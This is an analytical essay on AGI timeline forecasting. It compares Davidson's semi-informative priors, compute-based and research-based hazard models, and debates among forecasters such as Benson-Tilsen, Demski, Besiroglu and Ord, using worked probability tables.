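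Anyone who counts every calendar year equally also has to choose a starting date, and an early enough date makes equal weighting hard to defend. Davidson considers the suggestion that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Under equal weighting, seven thousand years of failure would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the forecaster thought beforehand. He rejects this because technology changes much faster now than it did in antiquity, so a modern year should count for many ancient ones. When he weights the years by economic growth, the whole period before 1956 counts as only about 220 modern years. A forecaster who makes this correction for antiquity needs a reason not to make a similar one for the difference between 1980 and 2026.

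### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's report is the most careful attempt to forecast AGI from elapsed effort. He asks what someone isolated since 1956 should believe in 2021 if their only news each year was of the years, researchers and compute spent on AI, and that AGI had not arrived. His definition of AGI is demanding, because software must match the best people at practically every kind of mental work without costing more than a person would. He calls his forecasts semi-informative priors because they add some common sense to Laplace's rule but ignore what AI systems can do.

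The model has four inputs. Two of them, the trial definition and the number of virtual successes, are familiar from the discussion of hazards. The others are the start of the search and the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first trial. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next m trials, after n failures, is

P = m / (b + n + m)

where b is one less than the inverse of the first-trial probability. Laplace's 50% makes b equal to 1. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, b is 299, as though the search had already failed 299 times before it began. The formula shows how heavily initial scepticism can weigh. For the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, after 64 failures, Laplace's version gives 16/81, or 20%. With b at 299 the answer is 16/379, or 4%.

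Davidson chose 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with four groups of past cases, and he describes the arguments as fairly weak. He thinks the most relevant group is ambitious technologies that an established scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successful efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years, and makes an adjustment because the list leaves out failures. A value of 1 in 300 corresponds to a 25% chance of success in a century of effort. In another comparison, he supposes that scientific fields are now trying to build about ten technologies as transformative as AGI. Since he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, the first-trial probability of each should be below 1 in 100. He derives an upper limit of 1 in 130 from how rarely inventions have transformed work and society. His last comparison is with mathematics, where about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures have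 been resolved each year, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

The choice of comparison cases, which informs the first-trial probability, makes a very large difference to the result, as Epoch AI stresses in its explanation of the model. Keeping calendar years as trials, Davidson finds a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1 in 50, 9% if it is 1 in 100, and 1.5% if it is 1 in 1,000. Halving the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 matters much less, lowering the central estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

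The central estimates for 2036 given earlier, 4%, 8% and 15%, also move with the first-trial probability and the start of the search.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total research done | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

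Davidson converts years to research by assuming that the 1-in-300 figure describes a typical field, in which research effort grows 4.3% a year. AI research was growing about 11% a year, so it completes trials faster. He converts research to compute by assuming that about five doublings of the largest training run do as much as one doubling of all the research done so far. These conversions are speculative, but they give all three versions the same initial view of how hard AGI is.

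His overall estimate of 8% combines the different kinds of trial. He gives each kind 30% of the initial weight and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then shifts weight toward the versions under which AGI's absence so far was most likely. The low end of his range, 1%, uses a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, gives no weight to compute and gives 20% to impossibility. The high end, 18%, uses 1 in 100 and gives 80% of the weight to a late start. According to Epoch AI, extending the central version gives about an 11% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2100, compared with Cotra's 47% by 2050 for TAI.

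Two of his inputs have since changed, with opposite effects on his forecast. The failure to build AGI by 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. But he also greatly underestimated how much compute the largest training runs would use. His central case assumes that the largest run in 2036 will cost $1 billion and that computation will be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, which implies about 6.5×10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 used about a thirteenth of that in 2025, and if the largest run grows fivefold a year, it would pass that figure early in 2027.

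We can update the model by measuring everything in OOMs. Davidson's central assumptions imply about a 6% chance that the first doubling of research, and so the first five doublings of compute, will produce AGI. This makes b about 24 OOMs in the formula, which then reproduces his published results for compute to within a percentage point: 7% if spending on the largest run reaches $100 million by 2036, and 13% if it reaches $100 billion. The middle row below applies the same inputs to the ten years from 2026.

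| Starting assumptions | Ten more years | Seven more OOMs | Four more OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule from 1956 | 12.5% | 25% | 16% |
| Davidson's central scepticism, from 1956 | 2.6% | 14% | 8% |
| Gott's rule with a late start (2000, or 10^21 FLOP) | 28% | 55% | 41% |

The compute figure is higher in every row, even with the slowdown. But the rows differ from each other as much as years differ from compute, and neither ignorance nor the growth of training runs determines which row to use. Davidson also considers a forecaster who accepts an upper limit on the requirement. If the probability is spread evenly across the OOMs between 10^21 FLOP and evolution's 10^41, with 20% set aside for larger amounts, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 15% or 29%, depending on spending. Starting from Grok 4's training compute, seven more OOMs would have a 36% chance of reaching AGI. Davidson's own family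 of rules cannot represent such a belief, because it has no last trial. If it is made to put 90% between 10^20 and 10^40 FLOP, more than half of the probability falls in the first three OOMs.

An academic who reviewed the report objected to reducing this uncertainty to one number. We give a 50% chance of heads to a coin we know is fair and, by symmetry, to a coin of unknown bias, though we know much more about the first. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted probability distributions and choose the action with the smallest worst-case weighted regret. Davidson replied that his method suits anyone who maximises expected value, and gave an example in which the two approaches conflict. Five forecasts have equal weight, and AGI is near in only one of them. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. The expected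 value of investing is 0.6, so Davidson's method favours not investing. But not investing could lose 2 compared with the better choice, while investing could lose at most 1, so the reviewer's rule favours investing. The objection doesn't change the probability of AGI, but it affects how much should depend on choosing between 2.6% and 14%.

The same reviewer worried that the chance of success is unlikely to stay constant, since AGI may need several breakthroughs in turn and a hostile government could stop the research. Davidson had tested versions in which AGI requires many steps. After about 50 years, their results are within a factor of two of the simple model's, because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain and there may be only one. The chance falls sharply if we know that more than one remains. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one independent step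 is left, 4% if two are left and 0.8% if three are left. Solid evidence of several missing breakthroughs would therefore support scepticism much more strongly than ignorance about dates does.

### Whether more ignorance means a later date

People often treat a later forecast as the humbler one. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue about Cotra's method, an invented character named Humbali reasons this way. Humbali points out that Yudkowsky puts more probability on each year before 2050 than Open Philanthropy does. This more concentrated distribution has lower entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Humbali concludes that, to the extent Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move toward the distribution with the highest entropy, which would make his AGI forecast later. Yudkowsky's own character in the dialogue rejects the inference.

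He is right to reject it, because Humbali measures entropy over years without saying so. Suppose developers cross seven OOMs in the next ten years and another thirteen in the 65 years after that. One forecaster spreads probability evenly over the 20 OOMs and gives the first decade 35%. Another spreads it evenly over the 75 years and gives the first decade 13%. Measured over years, the first forecast has 6.0 bits of entropy and the second has 6.2, so the first forecaster looks overconfident. Measured over OOMs, the first has 4.3 bits and the second has 4.1, so the second forecaster looks overconfident. Each could tell the other to be more humble, which would push the first toward later dates and the second toward earlier ones.

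Humbali's advice is also incomplete, because spreading probability as widely as possible over future years requires choosing a last year. An even spread from 2026 to 2100 has its median in 2063, and one from 2026 to 3000 has its median in 2513. Davidson makes the general point that an arbitrary end-point for an even spread makes the probability of every trial arbitrary. The compute argument at least has a candidate end-point, the computation done by evolution, which critics can dispute on the evidence. It is hard to think of any fact that would set a last possible year for AGI.

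Toby Ord also spreads his uncertainty over dates, but he bases the spread on other people's forecasts rather than on a rule. In his 2026 essay on broad timelines, he argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone with a wide distribution. Anyone with a narrow one must believe that peers who disagree are very unlikely to have the better view, although Ord reckons they have it half the time. He adds that forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI early, and his single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028. Yet he gives only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

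Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. He reasons that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, so a one-in-five chance of being too late still leaves 80% of its expected value. He also warns that a broad range does not entitle a minister to plan for whichever date in it is most convenient.

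This distribution is wide but far more informative than a calendar-time prior. Gott's rule, counting from 1956, gives an 80% interval from 8 to 630 years away, a median of 70 years, and a 7% chance of AGI within five years. Applied to OOMs, the rule reaches 10% after 2.3 more OOMs, which would take a little over three years at the present rate, close to the lower end of Ord's interval. Ord does not derive his figures from compute, but several of the forecasters he draws on do. The forecasts he suggests averaging include Cotra's 2023 dates, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. His early median is therefore not independent confirmation of the compute argument, but it does not support giving every decade equal weight either.

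## Whether compute, research or time determines arrival

Gott's rule gave a 12.5% chance of AGI in ten years when applied to years and 25% when applied to OOMs, and ignorance alone gave no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on what causes AGI to arrive. If AGI gets closer only when training runs grow, we should spread our uncertainty about how far away it is over FLOP. If it gets closer when researchers have good ideas, we should spread that uncertainty over the amount of research. Some steps may also take a fixed time regardless of spending, and we should spread our uncertainty about those over years.

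Forecasters can test how much they think compute and research matter by imagining ten years in which one of them stops advancing. In the first scenario, no company can use more computation than it does today, but AI researchers keep working. In the second, training runs keep growing, but everyone uses today's methods. A forecaster who expects nearly as much progress in the first scenario as in the real world should give compute little weight, and one who expects this of the second should give research little weight.

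### A hazard with three inputs

One formula for the yearly hazard can hold all three inputs:

h(t) = a + b · x′(t) + c · r(t)

The term a is the hazard that each year brings regardless of compute or research, b is the hazard per OOM, and x′(t) is the crossing rate. Research effort, r(t), is the year's research as a multiple of the 2026 level, and c is the hazard from one year of research at that level. Setting a and c to zero gives the compute argument, and setting b and c to zero gives the same hazard every year. The chance of AGI within a decade is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly hazards over that decade.

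Suppose the hazard would be 1% a year if only time mattered, 5% per OOM of compute (3.5% a year at present growth) if only compute mattered, and 2% a year if only research mattered. These figures are illustrative, but their proportions roughly match Davidson's central estimates for the three kinds of trial. A forecaster then gives each input a weight. With equal weights and seven OOMs of compute growth in the decade, time contributes 3.3 percentage points to H, compute 11.7 and research 6.7, so H is 0.217 and the chance of AGI is 19%. The last column uses the slowdown after 2030 described earlier, which leaves four OOMs for the decade.

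| Weight on time / compute / research | Chance in a decade of 7 OOMs | Chance in a decade of 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 30% | 18% |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 18% | 18% |
| Equal | 19% | 15% |
| 10 / 70 / 20 | 26% | 17% |
| 30 / 20 / 50 | 18% | 16% |

The weights matter most if compute keeps growing fast. If compute growth slows, every row that gives research or compute most of the weight is between 16% and 18%. The table holds research effort at its 2026 level. If research effort grew 11% a year, the rate Davidson used, the research-only row would rise to 30%.

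Forecasters learn the weights only slowly by waiting to see whether AGI arrives. A forecaster who initially gives equal weight to the time-only and compute-only rows, and then sees seven OOMs pass without AGI, should move only to 56% for time and 44% for compute. Forecasters therefore have to learn the weights mostly from evidence about partial progress.

Adding the three terms also assumes that any one input could bring AGI without the others. This fits the view that compute and ideas are substitutes. If AGI needs both enough compute and some missing ideas, it arrives only when the later of the two does. Suppose there is a 35% chance that developers reach the required compute within a decade and a 40% chance that somebody has the ideas by then. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is 14%, and the chance of having at least one is 61%. If whatever brings the compute also brings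 the ideas, the chance of having both is close to 35%. Much of the dispute between people who emphasise ideas and people who emphasise compute is about which of these three numbers to use.

### The case for ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher on AI alignment, thinks AGI needs both compute and research. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he says Shulman's version of the compute argument is valid only if all the needed inputs are growing. He thinks one of these inputs is the work of a few great thinkers on what intelligence is, with results on the level of gradient descent (the method that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors) or universal computation. He argues that AI has many more researchers than it used to, but that they resemble one another and mostly scale up or vary existing ideas. He adds that extra people hardly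 help when each insight depends on the one before.

His objection also affects the ceiling on the compute requirement, which Shulman and Cotra base on the idea that a computer could, at worst, rerun evolution. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but he expects that first attempts would produce nothing interesting, with simulated creatures never getting beyond what the programmers had built in. More detailed physics or a search over many worlds might help, but would take more compute. The shortcuts meant to make artificial evolution need less compute than natural evolution might also remove the variation that made natural evolution work. If he is right, 10^41 FLOP is enough only for somebody who already has several of the missing ideas, and a forecaster should put more probability on no reachable amount of compute being enough.

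He gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years and another 40% to 45% over the following 45 years or so, with a median around 2075. He describes these as rough guesses and says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI needs. He thinks some ideas are still missing but doesn't know how many, so the last might be only a couple of decades away. His probability per year therefore about doubles after the first period. If the chance of reaching enough compute in a decade is 35%, his 3% to 10% implies a 9% to 29% chance that the ideas are found in time.

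To build a proper model, he would start from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a given number of events to happen when they come at a steady average rate. Here the events would be insights, and he would use a mixture because we don't know how many are left. He would then rescale time by the number of people doing original AI research, so that the model measures time in research effort. The hazard under such a model starts near zero if several insights are missing, and rises as they come in.

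Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's method instead concerns how far a new idea can lower the compute requirement. Under an even spread over 20 OOMs, an idea that lowers the requirement by three OOMs immediately raises the probability that available compute is enough by 15 percentage points, about as much as four years of fivefold annual growth in training compute. In his 2021 dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy suggests that this makes Cotra's estimate a soft upper bound, since a new paradigm would only bring AGI sooner. But the character then allows that not knowing how to build AI might add OOMs beyond what biology needed. Yudkowsky's character agrees, and adds that Cotra's proposal already uses about ten trillion times the computation of the single brain on which earlier forecasters based their estimates. The possibility of new methods therefore makes a forecast based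 on current ones less certain without showing which way to correct it.

Even if AGI requires a new idea, it isn't necessarily far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries on the way to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The timing of AGI then depends on how large the next discovery has to be.

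That list also allows a crude test of whether arrival depends on compute, research or time. It has one landmark in the 43 years between 1967 and 2010, and three more in the 14 years between 2010 and 2024, so the rate per year rose about ninefold. But frontier compute grew by only five to nine OOMs in the first period and about ten in the second, so the rate per OOM only about doubled. Landmarks have therefore tracked compute much more closely than time. The test cannot separate compute from research effort, though, because the number of researchers grew too. It also relies on a list of six items chosen in hindsight, and recent discoveries may look more important now than they will in forty years.

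### The debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski

In a 2025 exchange, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen asked the alignment researcher Abram Demski how anyone could put AGI by 2030 at 60%. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the AI companies' present work leads to AGI by then below 4%. He said that most people never have the kind of idea that is needed, some have one once, and only an epochal genius has several. He added that having ten times as much free time does not produce such ideas ten times as fast. He accepted that AI tools could speed up the research that matters, but probably not by more than about twofold. Because there is little evidence that researchers already have the necessary ideas, he concluded that our view should be fairly uninformed, which means spreading the forecast over a wide range of dates and leaning late.

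That last step repeats a mistake from the previous section, since a spread-out forecast is late only if the probability is spread over years. But Benson-Tilsen has a reason for spreading it over something like years, which is that the research he cares about has barely sped up. His conclusion depends on that claim, because ignorance alone would not support it.

Demski disagreed about what kind of work is left. Some fields depend on rare insights, but in his experience people can often make an ordinary algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by finding several small improvements. Researchers improve rocket engines several times in a career without being geniuses. AI developers can also learn easily, because they can try things and see whether they work. He pointed to two changes of method, training on human feedback in 2022 and on problems with checkable answers in 2024, as signs that companies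 don't keep scaling one method after it stops producing worthwhile gains. He also thought AI systems might not need much creativity if they could take over the laborious parts of research and leave people free to think.

He also objected that Benson-Tilsen's reasoning would have implied that bridges were a long way off, since a pile of steel does not implement the idea of a bridge either. The odds change because people are trying to build one.

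Demski's forecast was concentrated in the next few years, and Benson-Tilsen asked why the chance was not a constant 10% a year. Demski answered that growing investment in computing clusters was speeding up progress and could not continue beyond 2030 without something extreme happening. If superintelligence had not arrived by then, the yearly chance would fall sharply, both because compute would grow more slowly and because the failure would be evidence against the whole approach. The hazard formula also gives a lower yearly chance when compute grows more slowly, but the drop is sharp only if most of the weight is on compute. When growth falls from 0.7 to 0.2 OOM a year, the hazard falls from 3.5% to 1% if only compute matters, but from 2.2% to 1.3% with equal weights.

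The formula also shows that Demski's number is far higher than ignorance could justify. A 60% chance within five years requires a hazard of about 18% a year. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, this is 26% per OOM. Even if effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, it is 15%, three times the figure from an even spread over 20 OOMs. Demski compared the two of them to people watching water rise behind a dam, one of whom thinks the top is very high while the other thinks it doesn't look so tall. Both accept that the water is rising quickly. They disagree about the probability per OOM, and Demski based his view on what models can already do.

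### The case for compute

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer, who in 2023 thought AGI by 2043 very unlikely, gave only a 60% chance that researchers would find suitable algorithms by then. They thought it was clear that nobody had them yet. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that algorithms and compute mostly trade off. He guessed that machine learning from 2013 could do more or less anything that machine learning did in 2023, given much more compute and some fiddling. A list of unsolved problems is therefore weak evidence that ideas are missing, because researchers have only tried those problems with limited compute, and they might be easier with plenty. He added that much of what looks like invention in AI is finding algorithms fast enough to run on the machines available.

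Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, extended the thought experiment to imaginary chips that perform 10^50 FLOP per second. He thought people would then have AGI within two years, and put about 90% probability on 2023 algorithms being enough. In his example, developers use about 10^50 FLOP to train a single model simultaneously to predict all the data people have ever produced and to play every game ever made.

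This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no amount of compute could make up for missing ideas. It doesn't settle what will happen in the near future, because 10^50 FLOP is about 23 OOMs beyond Grok 4. Spreading probability evenly over those 23 OOMs puts 30% on the next seven, but Benson-Tilsen could accept Greenblatt's claim and still put nearly all of his probability on the upper half of the range. Christiano's point is a stronger objection to Benson-Tilsen's view, because it weakens the evidence that missing ideas are what holds AI back today. A model trained on 10^26 FLOP may be weak because of its algorithms, its size or both, and no experiment has yet separated the two at the scale that matters.

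Another argument for compute is that it also leads to better algorithms. Algorithms have improved at about the same pace as hardware, both in AI and in computing generally. One explanation is that researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, so more compute leads to more discoveries. If so, the research term in the formula partly reflects the effect of compute, and a forecaster who weights the two terms equally gives compute too little weight.

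One critic compared this with the history of flight, which required both powerful engines and theory. Inventors failed for centuries and then succeeded soon after engines became powerful enough, but the Wright brothers beat Clément Ader, Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley, who had concentrated more on engine power than on the theory of flight. The critic also suggested that hardware and algorithms might keep pace with each other because something else limits both, such as how fast people learn, researchers communicate or the economy grows. The defender replied that such a common cause should have made other technologies improve as quickly as computers, and they haven't. He also argued that the theory behind deep learning is famously shallow, and that most progress comes from tinkering, scaling and writing more efficient code.

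His reply makes the most general common causes, like economic growth, less plausible, but a cause specific to computing could still explain the match, since researchers in both fields work on software, share tools and get quick feedback. Whitfill and colleagues assume the defender's explanation in their model of a compute slowdown, so their results don't independently support it.

### Counting abilities per order of magnitude

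Forecasters can measure progress in orders of magnitude of compute and still expect AGI to take decades. In *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Ege Erdil told Patel that he expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does to arrive around 2045, and Tamay Besiroglu expected it somewhat earlier. Both formerly worked at Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

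Besiroglu reasoned that over about ten years, frontier compute grew by nine or ten OOMs and AI gained perhaps three large abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning abstractly in fields like coding and mathematics. That is about one ability every three years, or every three OOMs. He suggested that replacing remote workers might take several more abilities, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and video as a person does. But he thought compute could grow by only three or four more OOMs before data centres, power and chip factories took up a sizable share of the world's output.

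His figure of ten years is slightly too low, since he measured from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Nine OOMs in 13 years is the familiar rate of about 0.7 OOMs a year.

The count can be converted into a probability by assuming that abilities arrive at random, at an average of one per three OOMs. The waiting time, measured in OOMs rather than research, then follows the kind of Erlang distribution that Benson-Tilsen suggested. If one ability is missing, the chance that it arrives within n OOMs is 1 − e^(−n/3). The table extends the calculation to more missing abilities.

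| Abilities still missing | Chance within 3.5 OOMs | Chance within 7 OOMs | Average per OOM over 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 90% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 68% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 41% | 6% |
| 4 | 3% | 21% | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 9% | 1% |

Besiroglu's three suggestions imply a 41% chance that seven OOMs of compute growth are enough for AGI, slightly more than the 35% from an even spread over twenty OOMs. His estimate is therefore no more pessimistic about the compute requirement than the usual form of the compute argument. The late date comes from the limit on growth, because if growth stops after 3.5 OOMs, the chance falls to 11%, compared with 17.5% under the even spread.

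The arrival date for the same three abilities depends heavily on whether time or compute sets the pace. If one arrives every three years, all three arrive by about 2034. If each takes three orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, they need nine OOMs, which developers would reach by about 2038 at 0.7 OOMs a year. If growth drops to 0.2 OOMs a year after the first 3.5, reaching nine takes until the late 2050s. Erdil's date of 2045 falls between the last two. He has also put the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at about 30%, so even a forecaster known for long timelines can be close to the numbers in the compute argument.

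The number of missing abilities is the weakest input. There is no agreed way to tell one ability from two, and raising the count from three to five cuts the seven-OOM chance by more than three-quarters. Toby Ord raises the same problem with benchmarks in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin. He says AI systems go from poor to nearly perfect scores on test after test, but nobody can say whether one or ten more layers of ability remain.

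Patel suggested that the next ability might need little extra compute, since turning a language model into a good chatbot took about 1% more and teaching models to reason took a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu replied that these steps look easy only in hindsight. Somebody trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text, and ways to make models run fast enough to be useful. He said people might once have thought that AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that taught itself chess and Go, needed only a few additions, as some now think of today's models. AlphaZero did not become a general reasoner when researchers tried it on other problems.

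On Besiroglu's account, compute comes first and later allows an idea that needs little compute. We would expect the same on Christiano's view, although the two draw opposite conclusions about dates. If Besiroglu's account is right, b deserves a large weight, and the dispute is then about how many OOMs remain.

### What remains if language models stall

Some researchers think language models will never become AGI. Steven Byrnes takes this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that works more like a brain. Commenters discussed what the chance of AGI in the next decade would be if he were right about language models.

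One commenter gave two reasons why the probability of AGI within ten years would still be substantial. First, he estimated that a person performs roughly 3×10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, and that this much computation cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. That is a 1.5-fold improvement a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chips. Researchers with modest budgets could therefore run many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime, and much larger training runs would also be affordable. Second, he expected developers to increase training compute by many orders of magnitude and invest far more in research, some of it on other approaches. He thought these considerations alone should not take anyone's probability above about 25%, and he put his own at about 20% if progress with language models fizzled out.

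The other participant asked why a human lifetime should be the reference point when evolution had far more data to learn from. The two agreed to put some weight on both. He also worried that people had got so used to expecting AGI in about a decade that they would go on expecting it after the reason for it had disappeared.

A 20% chance over ten years is a hazard of 2.2% a year, which is high for a world where the leading approach has failed. An even spread of probability over 20 OOMs of compute also gives 20% if developers cross only four of them, but a stall could slow growth further. Demski noted that if investors lost confidence, AI companies would have to rely on income from existing products. This weakens the commenter's first reason less than his second, because the cost of small experiments depends on chip prices, not on the size of the largest run. The compute argument is usually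 about the largest run, but thousands of small groups trying new methods on 10^24 FLOP each might matter more for a new approach than one run of 10^28.

### How much of the work takes time

The five points that Carlsmith subtracted for delays covered engineering, building up knowledge, choosing and designing experiments, winning institutional support and gathering data. He also pointed out that, without a Compute Fairy, many of the OOMs come from companies deciding to spend more. Investors may refuse to pay for the next run unless the last one gave impressive results. If six OOMs would be enough but the fifth looked disappointing, companies might never buy the sixth.

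Sanders and Allyn-Feuer thought learning on the job might take years even for a system with good algorithms. Companies hardly ever appoint a chief executive with less than two years of experience, however clever or well read the candidate is. An AI system could avoid this delay by learning faster than people do or by placing copies in a thousand firms and pooling what they learned. Christiano replied that a system that learned as well as a human would probably succeed in under two years, unless dividing the learning among copies was surprisingly inefficient. He added that no evidence so far suggested such large delays.

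Ord defends a version of the objection that holds however many copies of an AI are running. Some jobs depend on having lived through a financial crisis or another event that comes once a decade, and no copy can experience such an event before it happens. He puts the gap between superintelligence and senior-level competence at six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

This kind of delay matters a lot if AGI must be able to do every job, and much less if it only has to do AI research, where experiments are quick and it is clear whether they worked. If AGI means doing nearly all cognitive work, this supports expecting a modest delay after compute becomes sufficient. A constant delay of a few years only slightly lowers the probability assigned to the decade, so serial time could rule out early dates only if it delayed the discovery of methods, as Benson-Tilsen believes it does.

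### Evidence from recent progress

The years since 2024 offer some evidence about how much weight to give compute, research and time. Training compute for the best models has grown little over that period, yet Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen about 15 points a year, compared with about 8 before. If the FLOP in a training run were all that mattered, progress should have slowed.

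The FLOP used to train a single model is therefore a poor measure of progress over short periods. Compute in general may still be important, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose in these years and reasoning models use far more compute to answer questions. Better methods and more experiments arrived together, so the period is consistent with a large b if x counts effective compute, and with a large c if the methods would have come anyway. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year is ambiguous in the same way. It measures how fast methods improved while compute was growing quickly, which is not a direct measure of how fast they would improve on a fixed stock of chips.

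Ord also warns against extrapolating the recent gains because they are concentrated in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. An AI learning to run a profitable café by the same trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. If new methods for tasks like this depend on rare concepts, the research term should get more weight for AGI than for coding.

If AI systems do some of the research, how much it speeds up depends on how well research labour can replace compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two inputs must be used together and high when one can stand in for the other. Suppose research progress depends equally on labour and compute, and AI systems multiply the labour by ten while compute stays fixed. The second column shows the resulting research speedup. The third shows the chance of AGI in a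 decade for the forecaster who weights time, compute and research 30 / 20 / 50, if the speedup lasts all ten years and developers still cross seven OOMs.

| Labour and compute | Research speed | Chance of AGI in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Always needed together (elasticity 0) | 1 | 18% |
| Hard to substitute (elasticity 0.5) | 1.8 | 25% |
| Moderately easy to substitute (elasticity 1) | 3.2 | 34% |
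| Fully interchangeable | 5.5 | 48% |

The second row matches a case in which researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs and half writing code, and the coding becomes ten times faster. The total time falls from 1 to 0.55, a speedup of 1.8, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's limit of about twofold.

One commenter's argument against hard limits of this kind, made in a discussion of Erdil's views, rules out an elasticity of zero but not the other values in the table. The commenter argued that research would surely slow down a great deal if people thought fifty times more slowly, so it would be a suspicious coincidence if today's mix of labour and compute were exactly where extra speed stops helping. But an elasticity of 0.5 gives a large slowdown in one direction and a small speedup in the other without an abrupt cutoff. Making labour fifty times slower slows research by a factor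 of about 25, while making it fifty times faster does not quite double its speed.

The returns to software research on language models are hard to measure directly. Epoch AI has studied these returns in other fields. One participant in an Alignment Forum discussion wanted a study of language models based on companies' own records of staff numbers, algorithmic improvements and the compute used for experiments, but he thought companies were unlikely to share them.

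AI's own contribution to research also does not explain the progress up to 2025. The speedup in Epoch AI's index began in 2024, which one commenter estimated was at least 18 months before coding models were good enough to help researchers at AI companies. In 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly judged that self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. This may change once AI systems do a large share of the research. When Davidson added self-improvement to Cotra's model in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

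Ord doubts that coding is what limits AI research. People also have to decide which experiments are worth running and sometimes invent a concept, such as treating intelligence as compression, and he thinks current systems have not shown that they can do this. If they learn to, a company with ten times the chips could run ten times as many AI researchers, so the research term in the formula would start to grow with compute. Benson-Tilsen's complaint that one necessary input is barely growing would then no longer hold. Until then, the weight on research depends on whether more experiments and faster coding would turn up the missing ideas.

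## What the argument would have predicted in the past, and its published forecasts

Forecasters can test the compute argument on past decades. Carlsmith suggested this when he worked through Kokotajlo's exercise. He wanted to see what probability of AGI the method would have given, without hindsight, for each earlier millionfold increase in the compute used for the largest AI experiment. If it would have given a high probability every time, a high probability now means little.

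Kokotajlo thought the method would have given late dates for most of AI's history. Before about 2010, developers crossed only one or two OOMs a decade, whereas he expected five or six in the 2020s. Someone in 2010 who was 80% sure that twelve more OOMs would be enough would still have expected them to take sixty years or more. Nobody had grounds for such confidence, because researchers had not yet measured how neural networks improve with size. Kokotajlo guessed that leading experts in 2010, given a description of Amp(GPT-7), the giant language model in his thought experiment, would have doubted that it could write grammatical English. He thought a very astute observer might have started getting early dates from the method in 2015.

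Some forecasters in earlier decades used computing power to predict when AI would arrive. One was the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose forecasts came up in *AI Timelines*, a written debate between Habryka, Cotra and colleagues from November 2023. Cotra thought Moravec's record looked very good, because he had expected AI to become interesting once computers approached the power of a brain. Erdil recalled, second-hand, that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain by about 2010. If AI does so in 2037, it will have taken 49 years from the prediction rather than 22.

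Kokotajlo has also tried the reasoning on aeroplanes. He guessed that powered flight had to wait for engines that delivered as much power per kilogram as a bird's muscles. He and an assistant then collected data showing that the Wright brothers flew when engines had reached about that level. A critic objected that the match was off by an order of magnitude and that Kokotajlo already knew when people first flew. A defender answered that predicting AI to within an order of magnitude would beat every other method. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how quickly AI crosses orders of magnitude of compute. An error of one order of magnitude amounts to about a year and a half at today's rate, but it amounted to five to eight years before 2010.

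### An even spread, starting in 2012

Suppose a forecaster in 2012 had spread their probability for AGI's compute requirement evenly across the orders of magnitude (OOMs) between the roughly 5×10^17 FLOP that trained AlexNet and the 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution estimate. That range covers 23.3 OOMs. By the time xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, developers had crossed nine of them, which held 39% of the probability, without reaching AGI. About 14 OOMs remain, so the forecaster would now put 49% on the next seven.

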